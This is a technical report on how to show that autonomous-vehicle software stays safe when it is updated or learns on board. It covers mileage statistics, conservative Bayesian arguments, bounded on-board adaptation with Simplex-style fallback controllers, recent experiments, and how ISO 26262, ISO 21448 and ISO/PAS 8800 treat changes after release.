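Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) for the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The death rate has hardly changed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives a distance of 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate held for a full year, the distance would rise to about 303 million miles, because a safer human benchmark is harder to match. The table uses the 2025 death rate and Kalra and Paddock's older rates for injuries and crashes.

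| Event | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.10 | 272 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Driverless Future, a commentator's website, argues that dividing deaths by miles overstates how often human drivers fail, because one crash can kill several people. It gives 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. At that ratio, counting crashes instead of deaths would raise the 272 million miles to about 297 million.

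These distances also assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate near the human level to within 20%.

Fleets have grown since 2016. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's flood recall could drive 272 million miles in about four months. But Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged throughout, and the driving would happen after release, exposing the public to any fault. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million autonomous miles, but with many software versions, so that total isn't a test of the latest one.

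Frequent replacement leaves each version with a short record. If a version drives 2 million miles without an event before the company replaces it, the 95% upper limit on its event rate is 3/2, or about 1.5 events per million miles. That is below the human rate of reported crashes, but about twice the rate of reported injuries and more than 130 times the rate of deaths. If the company replaces the version because of one event in those 2 million miles, the limit rises to about 2.4 per million.

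### How small risks add up over many updates

Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a hazardous regression that the tests miss, and that the updates are independent. After a year of weekly updates, the chance that this has happened at least once is:

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 41%

To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the company would have to reduce the chance per update to about 0.1%. Real updates are not independent, because using the same tests every week tends to miss the same kinds of problem. Missed regressions may therefore cluster, with several in one year and none in the next, but the average stays at about one every two years.

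Releasing less often reduces the total risk from updates only if each larger update carries less risk than the smaller updates it replaces would have carried together. It also leaves known faults in vehicles on the road for longer.

A car that learned online after each of two trips a day would make 730 changes a year, none of them tested before taking effect. Even if each change had only a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a hazardous regression, about 7% of such cars would acquire one within a year.

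### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A company with a long safe record will want to use it as evidence that the next version is safe. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say one could reasonably object that this is too strict. They accept that a small change can sharply reduce reliability, but they consider this rare, so they think the old record is still relevant, though less so.

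Their argument is stronger for a small correction to hand-written code than for a retrained network. Yan and colleagues' experiments show that a new network can be as accurate as the one it replaces and still fail on different cases. This supports the stricter view of Ullrich and colleagues that earlier proofs no longer hold after fine-tuning.

Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which is a belief held before testing. Normally an assessor has to say how likely each possible failure rate is. The conservative version requires only a few claims the assessor can defend, such as being 80% sure that the developers met a certain target. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those claims.

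Suppose an assessor has confidence *c* that a version's true rate is at or below a target *r*₀, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding limit *r*. After *n* miles without an event, the least favourable prior places all of *c* exactly at the target and the rest just above the limit, which gives:

confidence = *c*·e^(−*r*₀*n*) / [*c*·e^(−*r*₀*n*) + (1 − *c*)·e^(−*rn*)]

Suppose the target is 0.1 events per million miles and the limit is 1 event per million miles. After 2 million failure-free miles, an assessor who started 80% sure that the software meets the target can be 96% sure that it meets the limit. An assessor who started 50% sure can be 86% sure, and one who started 20% sure can be only 60% sure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible. However, as these figures show,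 an assessor who overstates the starting confidence can reach almost any conclusion with little driving.

To use an older version's miles, the assessor also needs a reason to think that the new version is no worse. The results below apply the same worst-case reasoning to an old version with 2 million event-free miles and a new one with 500,000. The assessor starts 80% sure that the old version met the target. The first row ignores the old version, so there the 80% applies to the new one.

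| Evidence used | Confidence that the new version's rate is at most 1 event per million miles |
|---|---|
| The new version's miles alone | 86% |
| Both versions' miles, 90% sure that the new one is no worse | 88% |
| Both versions' miles, 95% sure | 93% |
| Both versions' miles, certain | 97% |

If a company is certain that an update did not make the software less reliable, the old version's miles count in full. A 10% doubt removes most of their value, because those miles provide no evidence against the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update damaged it. Salako and colleagues suggest basing the doubt on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability in the past. For example, if 2 of a company's last 40 updates made the software worse, it could justify about 95% confidence that the next one will not, provided that it had tested well enough to notice all such updates.

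Some changes justify more confidence than others. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger the safe action but cannot prevent it. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. In a nuclear plant, the safe action may be to shut down, but braking a vehicle is not always safe. A monitor that stops the car on a freeway could cause collisions that the old version would have avoided.

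In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) extend the method to software that engineers believe they have improved. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) extend it to changed vehicles in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose limiting a new system's early exposure and expanding its use as safe miles accumulate, which is one argument for staged release.

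The calculations above assume that every mile is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Ten thousand trips along one quiet road don't fit that assumption well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when test results may depend on each other. They found that unless assessors start with enough confidence, a growing run of successes eventually lowers their confidence that the system is reliable enough. One possible explanation is that a long run of successes could also come from a system that keeps repeating the same easy case. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim.

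Miles driven by an earlier version must also come from comparable conditions if they are to count towards the new version's safety record. A record from dry roads provides little evidence of how safely a version retrained for floods will drive in the rain.

### Fast releases and slow safety work

Before releasing a changed version, the company has to update the safety case as well as test the software. DevOps, a common way of producing software, links development and operation in a rapid cycle of releases and feedback. In their 2025 review of DevOps in automated driving, Nouri and colleagues collected 319 studies and sorted the difficulties into 11 groups, including testing, safety argumentation, certification and impact analysis.

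By one estimate, updating the safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, and a new feature or a wider operational design domain would probably take longer. Much of the delay comes from how companies organise the work. Safety specialists often work separately from developers and update their analyses by hand, and independent assessors tend to begin only when everything else is nearly finished. If a company released every week and each safety case took two weeks, engineers would have to base each new case on an earlier one that was still unfinished.

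The review collects several proposals for closing the gap. Developers and safety specialists can build the safety case alongside the software. They can divide the safety case into modules with agreed limits on what each component may do, so that a change within those limits leaves the rest of the argument valid. Such limits are easier to write for a brake controller than for a network that interprets a whole street. Software tools can trace which requirements and tests a change affects, though Nouri and colleagues say engineers still have to check the output.

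Companies report much faster testing than the two-week estimate might suggest. Kodiak, which develops driverless lorries, compares each week's latest build with its current stable version and adopts the build if it shows a significant safety improvement. That comparison needs to include negative flips, or a build that breaks 80 scenarios could pass because total failures have fallen. AutoX, a robotaxi developer, said that simulation and hardware tests let it update its software within two days. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Nouri and colleagues found that such reports cover testing in detail but include little about requirements and safety analysis.

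There is also little evidence for the proposed solutions. Nouri and colleagues found few peer-reviewed studies, and none in which researchers questioned any of the solutions they collected. They call for more research into how well those solutions work.

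## Letting a vehicle adapt within fixed limits

A company's vehicles keep driving with a fault while it prepares and tests an update, which took Waymo six weeks after the freeway incident of May 2026. Online learning could change a vehicle's behaviour within seconds, but the change would not go through those tests. Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting what the vehicle may learn and what the learned part may do.

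### Local differences and a consistent fleet

A central update has to suit every vehicle, but one car may have worn tyres while another tows a caravan, and each car's sensors age differently. If a knock turns a camera by half a degree, an object 60 metres ahead appears about half a metre to one side. A car could correct this within a few trips by comparing its camera with its radar, but a fleet-wide model can't be retrained around one car's camera.

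Identical parameters don't make vehicles equally safe. If two cars brake at the same moment from 15 m/s (54 km/h), one that slows at 8 m/s² stops in 14 metres, while one with poorer grip that slows at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres.

Waiting for an update also carries risk. The fault in the earlier example, which each vehicle meets about once in 1,000 days, would appear about 168 times in six weeks across a fleet of 4,000. But learning separately in each vehicle would prevent at most three or four of these events, because a vehicle has to meet the fault once before it can learn from it. Sharing adjustments across the fleet could prevent more, but would also spread any wrong ones. Even without on-board learning, a company can often respond within a day by restricting where its vehicles drive, as Waymo did. On-board learning helps most with conditions that one vehicle meets repeatedly, such as a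 bend on its owner's commute that ices over on winter mornings.

Burton and McDermid proposed adaptive online learning to make AI systems more robust and resilient. Ullrich and colleagues share that goal but object to the method, because a vehicle's safety would then depend on how its owner uses it. They want behaviour to be consistent across the fleet. Since the world changes, they recommend collecting data continuously and regularly rechecking that a system is still fit for use, much as Germany requires periodic vehicle inspections. This takes a lot of computing power and memory, so they favour regular offline learning and updates.

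Vehicles can come to brake at different times even if their learning has no bias. Suppose a car makes two trips a day, and each trip shifts the moment of braking by 0.01 seconds, earlier or later at random. After a year, or 730 trips, the standard deviation of the total shift is 0.01 × √730 ≈ 0.27 seconds, or about 4 metres at 15 m/s. In a fleet of 4,000 such cars, about 90 would brake at least 8 metres later than the version that engineers tested and released. A hard limit of 0.1 seconds either way would keep every car within 1.5 metres of that version.

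### Tyre grip, comfort and pedestrians

A vehicle can estimate tyre grip by comparing how hard it brakes with how much its wheels slip. The estimate becomes a learned parameter if the vehicle keeps it for the next trip. The case for on-board learning is strong here, because grip depends on the car's own tyres and current road conditions, and the next firm braking shows whether the estimate was right. The whole fleet can still follow one rule, such as leaving enough distance to stop, which answers much of the objection about consistency. Engineers can test that rule offline at every permitted grip value.

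Overestimating grip is more dangerous than underestimating it. A car braking from 20 m/s stops in 25 metres if it decelerates at 8 m/s², but needs 67 metres at 3 m/s². The vehicle should therefore be able to lower its grip estimate immediately but raise it only slowly, and never above the highest tested value. Gentle driving reveals little about grip, so the estimate may still be too high when the car first reaches ice.

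For comfort settings, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) tests a cruise control that learns a driver's preferred speed at particular places. When the driver presses a pedal, the algorithm moves the start of that correction earlier to allow for a delayed reaction, by up to three seconds of driving and by less near sharp bends. Because people tend to overcorrect, it then averages the driver's speed with the old speed profile, smooths the result and uses it on the next drive. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose significantly and drivers intervened significantly less often.

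Averaging slows the learning but does not limit it. If the old speed is 50 km/h and the driver speeds up to 60 on every drive, the profile moves to 55, 57.5 and 58.75 km/h and keeps approaching 60. A limit such as the legal speed has to be set separately. The study also contained no situations outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), so Schwager and colleagues could treat every intervention as a preference. On real roads, the software would first have to separate preferences from corrections of its mistakes.

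The objection about consistency is stronger for following distance than for comfort settings. The driver chooses changes to comfort settings and can override them, while a mistake in following distance can also injure people in other vehicles.

The timing of braking for pedestrians is poorly suited to online learning, and the case for retraining it offline is convincing. A single vehicle meets few real emergencies, and if it brakes late without hitting anyone, it may record the drive as a success. As in the earlier threshold example, frequent false alarms could also teach it to miss most hazards. Pedestrians also can't tell which of two identical cars has learned to brake later. Letting the vehicle learn only to brake earlier would remove that danger, but earlier braking can cause rear-end collisions, so it needs testing too.

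In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls in the air, an early example of online learning in a safety-critical vehicle. Engineers simulated a jammed tail surface to test whether the network could restore normal handling. The aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but the pilots encountered a tendency to oscillate in roll.

The F-15's network learned how the aircraft responded to commands, and instruments measured the error almost immediately. This resembles learning tyre grip, but it provides little support for learning to recognise pedestrians, because no instrument supplies the correct answer. The test pilots also had specialist training and enough height to recover from a mistake, whereas a car in traffic may be a second from a collision. NASA tested a single research aircraft, so its flights gave no evidence about thousands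 of vehicles learning to behave differently from one another.

### Ways to limit the learning

Where approval rules allow on-board learning, the simplest safeguard is to set bounds on the parameters that the vehicle may change. The company must then show that every setting within those bounds is safe. If the vehicle can adjust only a single grip value, engineers can test closely spaced values across the range. With ten adjustable parameters, testing only the highest and lowest value of each takes 1,024 combinations, and a fault could still lie between them. Bounds on millions of network weights offer little protection, because nobody knows which combinations would make the vehicle fail to detect a cyclist.

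Engineers can also let a component learn freely but limit its control over the vehicle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple safe controller. A monitor switches control between them. Researchers first proposed the Simplex architecture for testing new controllers and updating control software safely during operation. The safe controller may do no more than stop the vehicle, and engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

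*Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies this design to online learning. A "student" controller learns on the real machine, while a "teacher", a verified controller based on a simplified physical model, takes over when necessary and corrects unsafe learning. This is meant to guarantee safety at every stage, even if the student never learns the task. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the physical model and the sensor data.

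Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching from shielding, in which the system rejects or modifies individual actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. They also caution that a switching threshold based on tests provides empirical evidence of safety, not a formal guarantee.

The most cautious option is to record what the vehicle has learned without letting it affect driving. The onboard computer could train a copy of the model during the day, and engineers could test the copy by running it without control of the vehicle before allowing it to drive. That review makes online learning much slower.

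Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) argue in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* that online learning can invalidate a safety case that people have already accepted. They consider it more sensible to update the safety argument between missions, at well-defined points, because its main purpose is to convince people. During a mission, software can instead track a numerical measure of confidence, and the system can intervene if confidence falls too low. In their example, the measure is the probability that an unmanned aircraft is within two metres of the runway centreline while taxiing.

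### A switching decision

In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the monitor transfers control to the safe controller if the learned controller's proposed action would, within one time step, lead to a state from which the safe controller could no longer guarantee safety.

In an invented example, a vehicle travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. After a switch, the safe controller takes 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes and then slows the vehicle at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

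15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 23.25 metres

Engineers add a 2-metre margin, so the monitor must keep at least 25.25 metres available. At the start, the time left to switch is (40 − 25.25)/15 ≈ 0.98 seconds. At each check, the learned controller outputs a command to hold speed, and the monitor calculates how far away the obstacle would be one step later if the vehicle followed it.

| Time | Distance now | Distance after one more step | Decision |
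|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 38.5 m | Learned controller continues |
| 0.8 s | 28.0 m | 26.5 m | Learned controller continues |
| 0.9 s | 26.5 m | 25.0 m | Safe controller takes over |

The vehicle stops 3.25 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor had acted one step later, the vehicle would have stopped 1.75 metres before the obstacle, inside the margin.

On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the vehicle would need 42 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 6 m/s² would switch at the same moment as before, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h. Overestimating tyre grip can therefore make the fallback brake too late, as well as causing errors in the learned controller. To prevent this, the monitor can use its own cautious grip value and replace it with the learned value only when the learned value is lower.

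Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the original driving policy. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) uses an estimate of whether the vehicle can still recover to decide when a learned correction should act. In one scenario based on real driving logs, the vehicle approached a red light. The correction stayed inactive for the first nine seconds, intervened three times to change the planned path, and then left the original policy in control. This single scenario demonstrates the mechanism but can't show how reliably it works.

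### When the vehicle stops seeing the hazard

The switching rule works only if the vehicle detects the obstacle. If an adapted perception model stops detecting it, the monitor doesn't trigger a stop, and the learned controller stays in charge until the collision. Fixed limits on steering or braking don't prevent this. A vehicle limited to at most five degrees of wheel angle and 6 m/s² of braking stays within both limits if it drives straight into a pedestrian without braking. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the system's description of the scene omits a pedestrian, its later reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the real world.

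The fallback therefore needs a source of information that doesn't share the learned model's errors. For example, a separate radar or lidar (laser sensor) system could brake for any solid object in the vehicle's path without having to classify it. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses collision avoidance when obstacle detection is faulty. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking could have provided a second check, but it was inactive while Uber's system was driving. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is a weaker safeguard, because a pedestrian the model misses may look too ordinary to trigger it.

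Freezing the perception model prevents online learning from making it worse, but also leaves its existing blind spots in place.

### Experiments with adaptation

Goodman and colleagues developed their framework to track activity on the decks of US Navy ships. It uses several small image classifiers, each with a reserved set of weights and an active set that can keep changing. The active weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet safety and performance standards that the reserved weights do not, or, if operators allow it, whenever the active weights perform better. A human supervisor must approve the change unless the operator has turned off that requirement.

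A monitor can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. It can't measure accuracy on live images because they have no labels, so it relies on measures such as the classifiers' confidence.

In the tests, a classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly, but combined with fast replacement of old data, it kept accuracy higher when the rotation changed slowly. If the same pattern held for cars, on-board learning would handle an ageing camera better than sudden fog, which would weaken the argument that such learning responds quickly.

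However, Goodman and colleagues averaged the results of only three runs per test. They also describe the fast change as 10 degrees per step and the slow change as 5 to 20 degrees, so speed may not fully explain the difference. They left the parts of the framework that predict and certify future performance for later work.

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, updated a driving model while it was processing recorded scenes. The model scores 8,192 possible paths. *Centaur* groups 100 of them into five directions and adds up the scores for each direction. It then converts these totals into probabilities *p*ᵢ and measures uncertainty by their entropy:

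*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero if one direction has all the probability, and about 1.61 if all five are equally likely. *Centaur* uses gradients from up to four earlier frames to change the weights in one small step that reduces the entropy. The perception layers stay frozen.

Sima and colleagues also tested a fallback that used a similar measure of uncertainty and replaced uncertain plans with the nearest of 20 predefined paths. The table shows scores out of 100.

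| Method | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.4 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Original model with fallback | 99.7 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| *Centaur* | 99.5 | 85.9 | 92.6 |

The fallback was slightly safer but made very little progress. This is weak evidence against fallbacks in general, because the alarm should have sounded in only about 30% of frames, according to the paper's separate test of failure detection. That seems too few to explain so large a loss of progress.

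On 229 difficult scenes, *Centaur* raised the overall score from 56.5 to 74.1, but the score for yielding, for example to pedestrians, fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Only 11 scenes tested yielding, so the fall could be due to chance, but the higher overall score still hides a possible regression in an important safety behaviour. Lower entropy makes the model more confident but doesn't guarantee that its choice is right. In one example, the model was confident in a wrong choice and the update didn't change it. Each scene covered only a few seconds, and the model's choices didn't affect what happened next, so the results don't show how repeated updates would affect a long drive.

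*Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) tested adaptation on a real unmanned ground vehicle. The researchers trained the vehicle on 24 human demonstrations, then let it continue learning as it drove around obstacles, while a safety filter checked its proposed movements. They then froze the final policy and tested it on a cornering task they had kept out of training and tuning. This is much closer to offline retraining than to unrestricted online learning, because the policy they tested could no longer change.

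*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes field tests with nine cycles of driving and fine-tuning, in which an expert could take over. When another vehicle cut in, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but the system gradually learned to steer behind the vehicle, which avoided unnecessary stops. If engineers had approved the system on the basis that it would stop, however, their approval would not cover the new manoeuvre.

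*Learning from Human Driving* (2026) proposes a faster process in which the system collects human interventions and updates its driving policy when it has enough data or its performance stops improving. The new policy replaces the old one immediately. People monitor the driving, but they may intervene for comfort as well as safety.

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) checks feedback before a robot learns from it, but it also adapts the "Safety Inspector" that produces the feedback. If the inspector learned to tolerate a hazard, it could stop correcting the planner for doing the same. A vehicle using this approach would still need a separate monitor that does not learn.

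A vehicle can get some of the benefits of adaptation without changing its parameters on the road. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on module in advance. As the vehicle drives, the module proposes several paths, and another model chooses the one with the best expected outcome. In simulation, this method improved performance in familiar, unfamiliar and safety-critical scenes.

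## How ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat learning after release

Carmakers usually justify safety decisions, such as how far a vehicle may adapt, by referring to industry standards. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to most driving software, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO/TS 5083 adds a framework for automated driving. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells the full texts. Its free previews include the contents pages, scope and introduction but few of the clauses, so some questions about learning after release can't be answered from them.

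A hypothetical update to a pedestrian detector shows what each document covers. The detector uses a camera and a neural network. On a wet evening, version 7 doesn't recognise a man under a large umbrella, and the car brakes late. Engineers add recordings of pedestrians with umbrellas to the training data and produce version 8.

*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as addressing AI-specific problems that are not fully addressed by ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, or ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It also reports little guidance on combining the three standards, which can leave a company with duplicated documents and inconsistent practices.

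### ISO 26262: a change without a fault

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes such as change management. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) applies to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. It therefore doesn't cover the missed pedestrian in the example, where the camera, chip and code all worked, though it would cover a memory error that altered one of the network's weights.

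It is less clear whether poor training data counts as a fault. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the standard's first edition in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* and listed training-set defects among the faults specific to machine learning. They thought the standard's existing failure analysis could handle the resulting wrong outputs. Scholz and colleagues say that the standard does not address failures caused by inadequate data. Both views have some merit. Labelling people under umbrellas as parasols is a mistake that a quality check could find, but leaving umbrellas out of the data because nobody thought of them is not a mistake of that kind.

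**Configuration management**, covered in Clause 7 of Part 8, means recording exactly which items make up a version so that engineers can identify and rebuild it. The record for version 8 would need to list the weights, the training and test data, the training code and the tools that prepare the model for the car's chip. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different model even from the same training set. A company should therefore also keep the weights, because it might be unable to recreate version 8 from the data and training code alone.

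Clause 8 covers **change management**. Its headings list the steps in order: planning, the change request, analysis, evaluation, and implementing and documenting the change. The request for version 8 would describe the umbrella incident, the impact analysis would list what retraining could affect, and someone would accept or reject the change. The analysis is the weak step, as it is for any retrained network. With online learning, the vehicle implements the change before anyone has requested or analysed it.

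**Verification** under Clause 9 requires engineers to plan, specify and carry out checks and evaluate the results. They would have to repeat the relevant checks for version 8, but some were designed for hand-written code. Salay and colleagues assessed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the first edition, 34 of which apply to individual components. Testing extreme input values works for a neural network, as does injecting faults, for example by changing weights at random. Reviewers can't read through a network as they would read code, so a walk-through needs adapting. A rule against using the same variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network. Engineers could therefore complete a checklist in which some entries provide no evidence of whether version 8 detects pedestrians.

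Carmakers also tune finished software with calibration data, such as a braking threshold for a particular model of car. A network's weights are numbers that a fixed program reads too, and a company that classed them as calibration data might present version 8 as new settings for unchanged software. However they are classed, changing the weights can alter the detector as much as rewriting its code would. Engineers can understand a braking threshold and test its whole range, but they can't do this with millions of weights. Part 8 has no separate clause on calibration data, and its preview does not show how the rest of ISO 26262 would class weights.

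**Proven-in-use credit** lets a company use a component's field record in place of some safety work. Clause 14 covers it, and its headings include an analysis of any modifications and an analysis of field data. Suppose version 7 has driven 50 million kilometres. To use that record for version 8, the company would have to argue that retraining the detector did not matter for safety, even though the aim was to change a safety behaviour. The record also includes the umbrella incident. Credit is easier to defend for unchanged parts, such as the camera. A car that learns online after every trip uses each set of weights for only one trip, so no set can build up a useful record.

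Salay and colleagues identify a deeper problem with ISO 26262, which assumes that engineers can fully specify a component and then check it against the specification. A learned detector has a training set instead of a specification, but the training set is always incomplete, and nobody can write down everything that makes an object recognisable as a pedestrian. They suggest partial specifications, such as a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall. This rule could remove some false detections, but it would not have helped version 7 to detect the man under the umbrella. They also suggest comparing detectors trained on different data and treating disagreement as a sign of possible failure. Retraining all the detectors on the same umbrella recordings might make them more alike, which would weaken this check.

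The standard also assumes that engineers can divide software into stable components. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end models, in which one network converts sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network may have no distinct pedestrian detector, and retraining on slightly different data can arbitrarily change its internal structure. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, likewise note that end-to-end systems are difficult to justify by standards alone because validated standards for them are lacking.

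### ISO 21448: known and unknown hazards

The missed pedestrian falls mainly under ISO 21448. The detector's failure to recognise people whose outline is partly hidden is a functional insufficiency, and the umbrella is a triggering condition that exposes it. The standard requires engineers to identify such conditions, evaluate the risk and reduce it. Scholz and colleagues explain that the standard uses acceptance criteria to judge the result, instead of the integrity levels, A to D, that ISO 26262 assigns to hazards.

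The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to reduce the known hazards by changing the design, and to find the unknown ones through analysis, testing and field monitoring. The table shows how the classification could change in the example if the umbrella fix works but retraining makes the detector worse at recognising wheelchair users.

| Scenario | Version 7 before the incident | Version 7 after the incident | Version 8 after the umbrella tests | Version 8 after wheelchair tests |
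|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man under an umbrella | Unknown, hazardous | Known, hazardous | Known, not hazardous | Known, not hazardous |
| Wheelchair user at dusk | Known, not hazardous | Known, not hazardous | Unknown, hazardous | Known, hazardous |

The classification therefore applies to only one version. If the company copied it from version 7 to version 8, its documents would still list the wheelchair scenario as known and not hazardous. Online learning makes the classification harder to maintain, because each update could move scenarios into the unknown group without anyone noticing.

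Scholz and colleagues say that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 emphasise monitoring a system's performance after release and managing distribution shift. When a model is updated, engineers must reassess their safety assumptions, and they need records that connect the update to earlier decisions. In the example, the safety analysis may have assumed that heavy rain affects only the camera image. The incident shows that rain also changes what pedestrians carry, so engineers should check where else they relied on that assumption.

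Field monitoring that relies only on a detector's output can't reveal the people the detector missed. A monitoring plan for version 8 should therefore include signals that do not depend on version 8, such as radar detections or a driver's hard braking.

ISO 21448 also has an annex on machine learning, which *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists as D.2, "Implications for Machine Learning". According to the preview of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), the newer document aligns that annex's concepts with those of ISO/TS 5083 and adds specific guidance on safety requirements for machine learning, safety analysis and evidence. The annex therefore probably gives less help with these tasks, but its public title does not show whether it discusses online learning.

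ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a vehicle's awareness of its surroundings, from emergency braking and driver assistance to full automation. It therefore seems to cover cruise controls that learn following distance, such as those Hyundai and Kia describe. According to ISO, an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance is covered by ISO/PAS 8800 but not by ISO 21448.

### ISO/PAS 8800: from requirements to testing

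A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) requires less agreement than a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. UL, a testing and certification company, says the adapted clauses come from Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262. Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 analyses where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning.

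ISO/PAS 8800 sets principles for building an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI parts of a vehicle, for each project. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Clause 7.4 describes the AI safety life cycle, from requirements to operation, and Clause 7.5 covers iterative development. When a test reveals a weakness, engineers may have to return to the requirements, the data or the design, but this does not require a vehicle to learn by itself.

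*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a traffic sign detector. The table applies Hawkins's lists of duties and documents to the pedestrian detector. The last row comes from ISO's headings, because Hawkins does not work through the operation phase.

| Phase | Duty | Documents produced | Gap for version 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
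| Requirements (Clause 9) | Trace each requirement to its source and report conditions in which the detector falls short | Definition of possible inputs, safety requirements, list of known insufficiencies | No definition covers every way a person can look |
| Design (Clause 10) | Justify the choice of model and add measures to reduce the risk from its errors | Architecture, development process, trained detector | Protective measures may rely on the errors that version 7 made |
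| Data (Clause 11) | Plan how to gather, check and maintain data, and analyse its weaknesses | Dataset life cycle, dataset requirements, evidence from each stage | A missing condition may become apparent only after an incident |
| Testing (Clause 12) | Test the detector alone and in the complete system, with pass and fail criteria | Verification and validation reports | Tests may omit conditions that version 8 now handles worse |
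| Operation (Clause 14) | Collect field data, evaluate risks and respond to them | Re-evaluated assurance argument | Field data may omit people the detector missed |

Hawkins's example starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert this into a limit on the chance of missing any one sign, then into a requirement that the detector correctly detect signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames.

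The same wording could hide a serious weakness in a pedestrian detector. A car travelling at 15 m/s with a camera that records 30 frames a second takes about 160 frames over 80 metres. If the detector missed a pedestrian in a random 5% of those frames, it would miss about eight, and the chance of missing five given frames in a row would be about one in 3 million. But errors tend to persist, because whatever causes them, such as an umbrella, stays in view from frame to frame. A detector that always missed one pedestrian in 20 and always detected the rest would also detect pedestrians in 95% of frames. Version 8 could therefore match version 7's score but miss some pedestrians in every frame.

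*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into measurable targets for each AI component. It says that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If the original 95% target was too weak, retesting version 8 against it would repeat the mistake.

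Hawkins also combines missed, false and misplaced detections into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Version 8 could miss more pedestrians and still maintain that score by producing fewer false detections. Engineers should therefore separately compare how many pedestrians each version misses.

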